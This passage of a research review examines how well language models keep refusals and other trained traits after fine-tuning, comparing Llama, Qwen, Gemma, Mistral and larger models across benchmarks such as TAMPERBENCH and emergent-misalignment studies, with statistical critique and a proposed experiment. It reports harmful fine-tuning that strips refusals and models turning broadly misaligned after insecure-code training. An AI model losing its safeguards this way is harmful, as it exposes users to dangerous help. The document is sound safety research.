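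Restricting which layers could change altered the slope from medicine to DIY, which was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. If the unsafe rate in medicine rose from 50% to 84%, a DIY rate that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers changed, so restricting layers would not protect every trait.

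The line also helps interpret the OpenAI results. If trait training had only made the model learn less of the bad medical advice, its health scores should have held up about as well as its broader alignment. But its scores fell by an average of 0.26 on the health tests and 0.10 on the broader tests, against 0.33 and 0.36 for the comparison model. This looks more like a shallower slope, meaning less loss of broader alignment for a given loss on the health tests, than like weaker learning. However, the scores are not rates of unsafe answers, and the comparison model was a poor match.

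Updating only the later layers and limiting changes to the first few tokens both protect a model only if whoever fine-tunes it agrees to use them. If they don't, the character training itself would have to make the slope shallower. Mukherjee and colleagues started from ordinary instruct models, so they did not test whether character training can do this.

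## How model families and developers compare

People who fine-tune a model rarely choose its size and safety training separately. They usually start from a finished model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, with whatever safety training its developer gave it. Several research groups have fine-tuned models from different developers in the same way, and their results help show whether family or parameter count better predicts how well a model keeps its trained traits.

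### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of modification

The broadest comparison is *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the TAMPERTEST measure described earlier and covers 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are base and post-trained versions of Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attacks. Hossain and colleagues modified each model in nine ways: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one method that alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

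The researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings for each model and kind of fine-tuning. They reported the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, excluding any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can select models that comply with every request but have little ability left. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

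All 21 models scored above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale in their worst case. Among the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and average scores across all the harmful modifications ranged from 0.82 to 0.85. These differences are too small to support a ranking of developers.

Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than harmful fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 over the two harmless kinds and 0.85 over the harmful ones. The 0.35 comes from the most damaging of 40 trials, so someone who fine-tuned the model once would probably see less harm. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any modification, so its worst case of 0.90 partly reflects refusals that were already weak.

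### What a worst-case search can hide

Let $h(c)$ be a model's harmfulness after fine-tuning with settings $c$, $u(c)$ its general ability afterwards, and $u_0$ its ability before. The benchmark reports

$$\max_c\, h(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(c) \ge 0.9\,u_0.$$

Suppose one model reaches 0.85 in 2 of 40 trials and stays near 0.2 in the rest, while another reaches 0.85 in all 40. Both get a reported score of 0.85. They are about equally unsafe against an attacker who can run 40 trials, the threat Hossain and colleagues set out to measure. But a company that fine-tunes once, with settings chosen for its own task, has a 5% chance of that result with the first model and a 100% chance with the second.

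Averaging over the kinds of modification doesn't fix this, because each score in the average is already the worst of many trials. The benchmark therefore gives little information about durability after a given amount of fine-tuning.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a strong attack can hide differences between models. Hossain and colleagues tuned two hardening methods on three 8-billion-parameter models. Against full-strength harmful fine-tuning, every version still scored at least 0.82. Against a shorter attack with mostly harmless data, tuning one method lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the base Llama-3-8B's score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

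Of the five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only one refused noticeably more often than the ordinary version after full-strength harmful modifications. That version, trained against simulated attacks with a method called TAR, still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. However, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version, so few developers would choose to use it.

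### Opposite directions in Llama-3 and Qwen3

If post-training makes safety more durable, a post-trained model should end up less harmful than its base version after the same modifications. Hossain and colleagues found this in Qwen3 and the reverse in Llama-3. The table gives average harmfulness over the harmful modifications, as scored by a small model trained to reproduce the main judge's ratings.

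| Model | Base version | Post-trained version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

The direction is consistent within each family, but the gaps at 8 billion parameters are small enough to be noise. Hossain and colleagues say that the Llama models had substantial safety training and that the details for Qwen are unknown. Post-training therefore didn't help in Llama, the family with the better-documented safety training.

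The reversal comes mostly from differences in the quality of the harmful answers. After the harmful modifications, the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B both refused 10% of requests, and the two versions of Qwen3-8B refused 10% and 11%. Llama's post-training seems to have taught the model to answer questions well, and it kept that skill after losing its refusals. Refusal rates differed noticeably between versions only for some of the smaller models. Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests and its base version 9%, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama refused 12% and its base version 20%.

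There is also some reason to doubt the scores for Qwen3. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from the unmodified Qwen3-4B and found five refusals and five incoherent answers. This is a very small sample, but it raises the possibility that the test format suited the model badly. If so, the low quality of its harmful answers may not reflect its safety training.

### The same search at 32 and 70 billion parameters

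Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search on two larger models. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. They tried a second kind on only one of the larger models, Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-8B.

The larger models had 30 trials instead of 40 and a much smaller set of harmful examples. Both differences should have lowered their scores, so the larger models were probably at least as easy to modify as the smaller ones. But Hossain and colleagues don't report refusal rates for the larger models, so better-written answers could account for the rest of the gap.

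Answer quality clearly matters among the smallest models. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and the base version of Qwen3-8B averaged 0.84, although they refused similar shares of requests (12% and 10%). Hossain and colleagues conclude that small models look resistant only because they are less capable. This is the problem with StrongREJECT scores described at the start.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, in which harmful fine-tuning cut refusals from 100% to about 1% in Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Because refusals fell almost to zero at every size, the result can't show whether any size lost its refusals more slowly.

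### One ordinary fine-tune for four models

Fine-tuning several models once, with the same settings, is closer to what most users do. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to repair safety after fine-tuning, and its unrepaired models allow this comparison. They include two generations each of Llama and Qwen, fine-tuned on GSM8K and, separately, on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, give the fraction of safe answers that each model retained.

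| Model | Unsafe before | After maths | After biomedicine | Safe answers retained, maths | Safe answers retained, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 12.5% | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 23.5% | 81% | 86% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 26.0% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 20.2% | 91% | 93% |

After the maths training, the two Qwen models had clearly retained more of their safe answers than the two Llama models. Learning less doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen-2.5 gained 22 points on the maths test and Llama-3.1 gained 4, although some of Qwen-2.5's gain may come from learning the expected answer format. After the biomedical training, neither family consistently retained more. Llama-2 retained more than Qwen-2 and finished with by far the lowest share of unsafe answers.

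Newer generations did not reliably keep more of their trained traits either. Llama-3.1 retained more than Llama-2 after fine-tuning on maths but less after fine-tuning on biomedicine, and the two Qwen generations differed little.

Results on HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, give weaker support for a family difference. After the maths training, the four models gave unsafe answers to between 14.7% and 17.3% of the 330 requests. With that many requests, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the final scores don't distinguish the models. The Qwen models again retained slightly more, at 94% and 95%, compared with 85% for Llama-2 and 93% for Llama-3.1.

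Djuhera and colleagues also fine-tuned all four models on two sets of harmful data, and the safety ranking depended on which set they used. After the first, Llama-2 was the safest, giving 38% unsafe answers on the test in the table, compared with 60% to 65% for the others. After the second, the two Llama models gave 94% and 96% unsafe answers, and the two Qwen models gave 72% and 77%.

### Four developers at 7 to 8 billion parameters

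Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, made a larger comparison on harmless data. They fine-tuned the post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters. They tried several training settings and ran each combination three times. They analysed 235 of the 264 resulting models, excluding those that failed to run or could no longer hold a conversation.

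Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, but the average conceals large differences between families.

| Model | Safe answers before | Effect of harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.9% | Little change |
| Gemma-7B | 92.1% | Significant decline, in all 11 categories of harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | Slight improvement on average |
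| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | Large changes in both directions |

Llama and Gemma are the most informative pair because they started at almost the same level of safety and are similar in size, so neither factor easily explains why only Gemma declined. However, Taraghi and colleagues could not run preference optimisation on Gemma for technical reasons. In the other families, that method gave less variable results than supervised fine-tuning, so Gemma may look somewhat more fragile than it would have with the full set of runs.

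The choice of model mattered more than the dataset, the learning rate or the number of training passes. Among fine-tuning methods, LoRA and a similar method tended to preserve or improve safety, while two methods that train only an artificial prompt tended to reduce it. The small effect of learning rate may be an underestimate, because the analysis excludes models that failed to run, most of which had been trained at high rates.

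Gemma's decline fits a smaller result in *RefusalGuard* (2026), where a later version, Gemma-2-2B, became substantially less safe after harmless maths training. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did too, so Llama's stability in the larger comparison may not extend to other versions or other data.

A family can also keep one trait under fine-tuning and lose another. Taraghi and colleagues tested fairness with questions such as who is bad at maths, where the text gives no basis for choosing between a boy and a girl and the right answer is "unknown". Llama, whose safety was stable, lost at least 30 percentage points of accuracy on these questions in a quarter of its runs. Qwen's accuracy held up best. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that, among fine-tuned models people had published online, scores for avoiding needless refusals improved by about 3 points on average in Llama models and worsened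 by 20 in Qwen models. Those models were fine-tuned on different data, so the gap may not come from the families themselves.

### Chance and unfamiliar data

Differences of a few points between families can easily be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending only on the seed. That 9-point gap is wider than the range of scores among Djuhera and colleagues' four models after the maths training.

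Taraghi and colleagues also found that the same dataset can change some models more than others. Llama-3.2-1B was much less harmful after fine-tuning on its own answers to the training questions than after fine-tuning on the original answers. A model family will probably lose less safety when the dataset resembles its own writing. To guard against this in a later test on programming data, they chose answers that none of their four families had written. Safety still fell, by about as much as in matched runs on conversations.

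### Closed models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without releasing its weights. Fraser and colleagues tested one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but reported its results separately because customers can't see or control enough of the process for a direct comparison with open models. The provider may also screen the training data, so the fine-tuning can differ from that of open models.

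Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, which allows a rough comparison. Based on the figures given earlier, after one pass over the data, the share of answers that did not fully comply with harmful requests was 72% of its starting level for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the developer.

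### Family or size

Hossain and colleagues' second evaluator scored all three post-trained Llama-3 models as more harmful after modification than all four post-trained Qwen3 models, regardless of size. Among the base versions, the two families' scores overlap, and the smallest model in each family has the lowest score. This suggests that between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, a developer's post-training predicts a modified model's harmfulness better than its size does. However, the evidence covers only two families, and the refusal rates at 8 billion parameters were almost identical.

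Fine-tuning on harmless data gives better evidence that model family matters. Gemma and Llama models diverged even though they were nearly equal in size and starting safety. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, Llama models also lost more refusals than Qwen models, and size had no clear effect. Gemma-2 reversed the usual size trend in the poisoning experiments.

Models in the same family can be trained quite differently. In Domingues and colleagues' comparison, for example, Gemma-4-31B changed much less than the two Gemma-3 models. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune would do better to test the exact version they plan to use than to rely on results for its predecessor.

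Size predicted the outcome better than family when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code. Only the largest post-trained models became broadly misaligned, and they came from three different developers. This section's comparisons between families include no models above 70 billion parameters, so family may predict the outcome less well for the largest models.

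## What else differs between small and large models

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model differs from an 8-billion-parameter one in more than size, and a DeepSeek model differs from both in most respects. Any of these differences could make size appear to affect how well trained traits survive fine-tuning, or could hide a real effect. Some arise when developers build the models, and others when researchers fine-tune and score them.

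### Unpublished safety data

A developer may put more safety work into its largest model, because more people will use it or because it could do more harm. The larger model would then keep its refusals better even if size made no difference. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size comes with twice as many safety examples, and that doubling the examples raises the share of refusals a model keeps by 5 percentage points. A tenfold increase in size would then appear to raise that share by 5 points. If the increase in size by itself lowered the share by 5 points, the two effects would cancel and size would appear to make no difference.

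Researchers can rarely check whether small and large models had the same alignment training. Hossain and colleagues describe the alignment training of the Qwen and Mistral models as unknown, and Bowen and colleagues say only that all eight of their model series had some. Matching models on their starting refusal rate isn't enough, because Perin and colleagues' versions of Llama-2-7B all refused nearly everything at first but kept very different shares of their refusals after maths training. To compare sizes dependably, researchers need to start from base models and give every size the same safety data.

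### Pretraining length and distillation

Developers often train every size in a family on the same text. Meta trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 210 for the larger. If long pretraining makes a model easier to damage, as Springer and colleagues found with a 1-billion-parameter model, the smaller Llama could look fragile just because it was trained on more text relative to its size.

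One check is to compare the two sizes after training on equal amounts of text, and again after equal amounts of text per parameter. Each version compared needs its own lowering of the learning rate at the end of training, because Rofin and colleagues link that step to fragility. Versions saved partway through pretraining have not yet had it.

Many small models are also trained partly to imitate the predictions of larger ones, which is called distillation. Google distilled the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 but trained the 27-billion version on text in the usual way. Gemma-2 is the one series that reversed Bowen and colleagues' trend, and its results alone can't show whether the reversal came from size or distillation.

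Distillation could bias a comparison in either direction. A student model might copy a teacher's refusals without undergoing the training that made them durable, or it might learn them more thoroughly because the teacher supplies a full set of probabilities for every token. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that distillation can pass on misalignment, so students evidently learn more than skills. To measure the effect, researchers would need two models of the same size, one distilled and one not, with the same alignment training and downstream fine-tuning.

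### Total or active parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein counted total parameters for mixture-of-experts models because every parameter might influence what emerges during fine-tuning. The order of their models changes if they are ranked by active parameters, the number used for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion, roughly half as many as a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which uses all 70 billion. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion and GPT-OSS-120B about 5 billion.

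The correlation between model size and the alignment delta for insecure code depends on whether size is measured in total or active parameters. Across the 12 open models, the correlation with the logarithm of size is 0.74 for total parameters and 0.58 for active ones. Without the logarithm, the figures are 0.83 and 0.42. Total parameters are probably the better guide to how much a model can store, and active parameters to how much computing it does per token. Nobody knows which matters more for durability, so studies should report both.

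Every open model above 70 billion parameters in that experiment is a mixture of experts, so architecture could also explain some of the trend. Schreiber and Goldstein mention an earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning damaged small mixture-of-experts models less than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. They argue that size matters more than architecture, because their large mixture-of-experts models did become misaligned. But they didn't have a dense open model of similar size to compare them with. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is dense and would allow that comparison.

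### Training settings and progress on the new task

Bowen et al. and Thede et al. used a single learning rate for every model size, which may change wider models more at each step. Schreiber and Goldstein's scaling rule could overcorrect by making the rate too low for large models, which would then keep their traits because they had learned little. Trying several rates at every size is safer than either approach.

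LoRA rank needs the same treatment. In Thede and colleagues' medium-sized models, higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks but also increased forgetting. So a rank that restricts one model size more than another will affect both how much each model learns and how much it forgets.

Models trained with poorly matched settings usually make unequal progress on the new task, which affects some traits more than others. Across Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints, loss of truthfulness tended to follow progress in learning insecure code, with an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.07 for loss of broad alignment. Comparing models at equal task loss should therefore correct fairly well for mismatched settings when the trait is truthfulness. For broad misalignment, researchers also need to control how long training continues after the model has learned the task.

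### Incoherent and convincing answers

Fine-tuning may leave a small model incoherent more often than a large one, so a comparison between them can depend on how incoherent answers are counted. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Only 918 were coherent, and 54 of those (5.9%) were misaligned. Counting the other 282 answers as safe would make the misalignment rate 4.5%, while counting them as misaligned would make it 28%. Reporting the aligned, misaligned and incoherent shares separately for each model size avoids having to choose how to count incoherent answers.

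Schreiber and Goldstein left completions marked as code out of the alignment scores, which may also have affected their results. This exclusion is reasonable for models they had just trained to write code, but for GPT-OSS-20B it may have removed nearly all the completions. That model's first delta was −1.46 with p = 0.151, which implies a standard error of about one point. Scores from 0 to 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so if the test treated each completion as one observation, at least one of the two copies had at most about 50 scored completions out of 720. The same calculation gives a similar limit for the first run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the standard error was only 0.17.

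Loss of ability can look like misalignment even when a model's answers are coherent. Domingues and colleagues flag models that show both a large shift and a substantial loss of capability, because a less able model can score worse on a judge's rubric without any change in its values. If small models lose more ability, they will look less durable than they are, so researchers should test capability before and after fine-tuning. Capable models give more convincing answers, which biases StrongREJECT scores against them, so studies should also report plain refusal rates.

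### Judge error

A judge that makes random mistakes adds noise to every model's score, which is more likely to hide a size effect than to create one. A false effect can appear if the mistakes depend on model size, for example if smaller models write more clumsily and the judge treats clumsy writing as a sign of bad intent.

Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score the same 100 completions. Their scores differed by an average of 2.27 points out of ten, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.63, just below a conventional reliability standard of 0.67. One judge gave the lowest or highest possible score to 81% of the completions and the other to 39%. The average score gap between completions from the insecure-code and secure-code copies was 1.04 points with one judge and 0.54 with the other. The published agreement figures combine completions from five models,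 so they can't show whether the judges were less reliable for small models.

Measuring each model's change from its own starting score, instead of its absolute score, makes results depend less on the choice of judge. Thede and colleagues compared ten judge models and found that this change typically varied by only 1.1 percentage points between judges. Researchers comparing model sizes should still have a second judge score every model and report how well the judges agree at each size.

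### Variation between training runs

Across the 11 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained with two seeds, the standard deviation between runs of the same model is about 0.53 points. To detect a true difference of $d$ points between two models 80% of the time, the number of runs needed for each model is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.53)^2}{d^2}.$$

That gives about five runs for a one-point difference and 18 for a half-point difference. Two seeds are enough to show that DeepSeek-V3.1 differs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but far too few to rank the models below 200 billion parameters, most of which had deltas near zero.

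Testing the same fine-tuned model repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. Thede and colleagues evaluated each model three times with different seeds, which averages out variation in the answers but not in the training.

### The size correlation recalculated

Schreiber and Goldstein reported a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the alignment delta for insecure code. Their appendix gives each model's result, so anyone can test how much the correlation depends on the largest models. For each open model, the table uses the total parameter count and the average delta over its runs. For GPT-4o, it uses a size of 200 billion parameters and a delta of 2.38.

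| Models included | Number of models | Correlation with size | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Without the three open models above 200 billion | 10 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Without GPT-4o as well | 9 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained models only | 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Post-trained models below 200 billion | 6 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The second row depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate that falls exactly on the 200-billion-parameter cutoff. GPT-4o matters less when all 13 models are included. The correlation with log size would be 0.62 if GPT-4o had 20 billion parameters and 0.78 if it had a trillion.

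Removing the largest models also narrows the range of sizes, which tends to lower a correlation even if the relationship is unchanged. The slope is a fairer comparison. A tenfold increase in size goes with an extra 1.3 points of misalignment (standard error 0.34) across all 13 models, and an extra 0.45 points (standard error 0.47) across the nine smaller ones. The estimate for the smaller models is therefore compatible with both no effect of size and the full 1.3 points.

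Schreiber and Goldstein also reported a rank correlation of 0.65. This measure uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't matter how far DeepSeek-V3.1, the most misaligned model, is from the rest. One or two extreme scores therefore can't fully explain the correlation. The correlation was also strong, at 0.76, when they used the share of misaligned answers instead of the average score.

But a rank correlation can't distinguish a steady trend from a threshold. If the four largest models had the four highest deltas in random order, and size made no difference among the other nine, the expected rank correlation would be 0.64, almost exactly the published figure. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold and acknowledge that differences between model families could explain the correlation. The stronger correlation for medical advice doesn't rule out that explanation, because it comes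 from the same 12 open models, with the same differences in architecture and training.

### A regression with both predictors

To separate size from prior alignment, researchers could fit

$$R = \alpha_f + \beta \log_{10} N + \gamma A + \delta\, A \log_{10} N + \varepsilon.$$

Here $R$ is the fraction of a trait that a model retains after a specified fine-tuning run, $\alpha_f$ is the baseline for model family $f$, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $A$ measures prior alignment, for instance as the logarithm of the number of safety examples. At a given level of alignment, a tenfold increase in size changes retention by $\beta + \delta A$, and the size hypothesis predicts that this sum is positive. The prior-alignment hypothesis predicts that $\gamma + \delta \log_{10} N$ is positive. The interaction coefficient $\delta$ is positive if alignment training protects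 larger models more.

The family baseline matters because families often cover different sizes. In Thede and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning changed how models handled incomplete requests mainly in the small and medium ones. The change was 54.9% for Gemma and 17.5% for Llama, with no comparable effect in Qwen. The experiment included no large Gemma model, so part of the apparent effect of small size may be specific to Gemma.

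Released models can't provide good estimates if alignment effort rises with size. In the simplest case, there is no interaction and $A = a + b\log_{10}N$ for every model. Substituting this into the regression gives

$$R = (\alpha_f + \gamma a) + (\beta + \gamma b)\log_{10} N + \varepsilon.$$

The data then determine only the sum $\beta + \gamma b$. If retention rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in size, size could account for all of the rise or none of it, and testing more models of the same kind would not settle which. The relationship between size and alignment effort is probably weaker in practice, but at a correlation of 0.95, researchers would still need about ten times as many models to get the same precision as if the two were uncorrelated.

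When a developer gives every model size the same safety data, the effect of size is easier to study. But $A$ then doesn't vary within the family, so its effect can't be separated from the family baseline. Researchers could compare families instead, but families also differ in other ways. Most developers don't publish $A$, so researchers usually can't tell whether it varies within a family.

Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models allow a crude version of the regression, without the interaction. The outcome is the alignment delta, so positive coefficients mean less durability. The measure of prior alignment is whether a model is post-trained. A tenfold increase in size adds 0.74 points of misalignment (standard error 0.45), and post-training adds 0.04 (standard error 0.50). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The two DeepSeek models contribute nothing to the size estimate, because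 they are the same size and the regression gives their family its own baseline. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from comparing DeepSeek with other families.

### An experiment that varies size and alignment independently

A sufficient experiment would train one family of models from scratch and set each model's alignment data independently of its size. For example, researchers could pretrain models of 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 15 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, at 100 tokens per parameter and without distillation. They would then make five versions of each. One would get no alignment data, and the others would get a small or large amount in either midtraining or post-training. All 20 versions would get the same ordinary assistant training, and those with less alignment data would get more neutral text so that every version of a model gets the same number of updates.

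The researchers would next fine-tune every version on harmless data, on data that opposes the trait, and on a harmless control set matched to the opposing data. With five seeds each, that is 300 runs, plus a search for a good learning rate at each size. For harmless data, they would compare the models at equal task loss. For opposing data, they would count how many examples it takes to halve the trait. Measuring refusals and at least one other trait, such as honesty, would show whether the answer is specific to refusals. Some versions would start with stronger traits than others, so the researchers would also need to compare versions that start with equally strong traits.

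Training the four models would take a lot of computation but is feasible. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the four models would need about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, 89% of them for the largest model. That is roughly 100,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 40% of its peak speed. With 9% more computation, the researchers could train a second 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 15-billion model's full 1.5 trillion tokens, which would show how much of any size effect comes from the amount of text.

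Adding alignment data throughout pretraining would require a separate pretraining run for each amount of data tested, so it might be affordable only for the smaller models. The experiment would also use models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters, so it couldn't test for a threshold at that size.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* already contains a small version of this design, with two sizes of Llama-2 and several amounts of safety data. More safety data helped about equally at both sizes. Averaged over the three fine-tuning tasks described earlier, using the full safety set instead of 1,000 examples lowered the share of harmful answers by 18 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 in the 13-billion one. The larger model's share was 14 points higher with the small set and 13 points higher with the full one, though most of that difference comes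 from a single task.

### Model suites that come close

Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI, has the best-controlled pretraining. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on essentially the same text in the same order. But they are old, and they are base models, so researchers would have to do all the alignment training themselves. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, ranges from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its pretraining and post-training data are public, so $A$ is known, but the institute trained the larger models on more text.

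The institute's Tülu 3 models are the most useful for larger sizes. They are dense models made from the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 with nearly the same published post-training recipe, including its safety data. Researchers could fine-tune all three to test the effect of size with prior alignment held almost constant. They could also repeat the post-training at the two smaller sizes with less safety data, which would let them vary size and prior alignment separately without any new pretraining.
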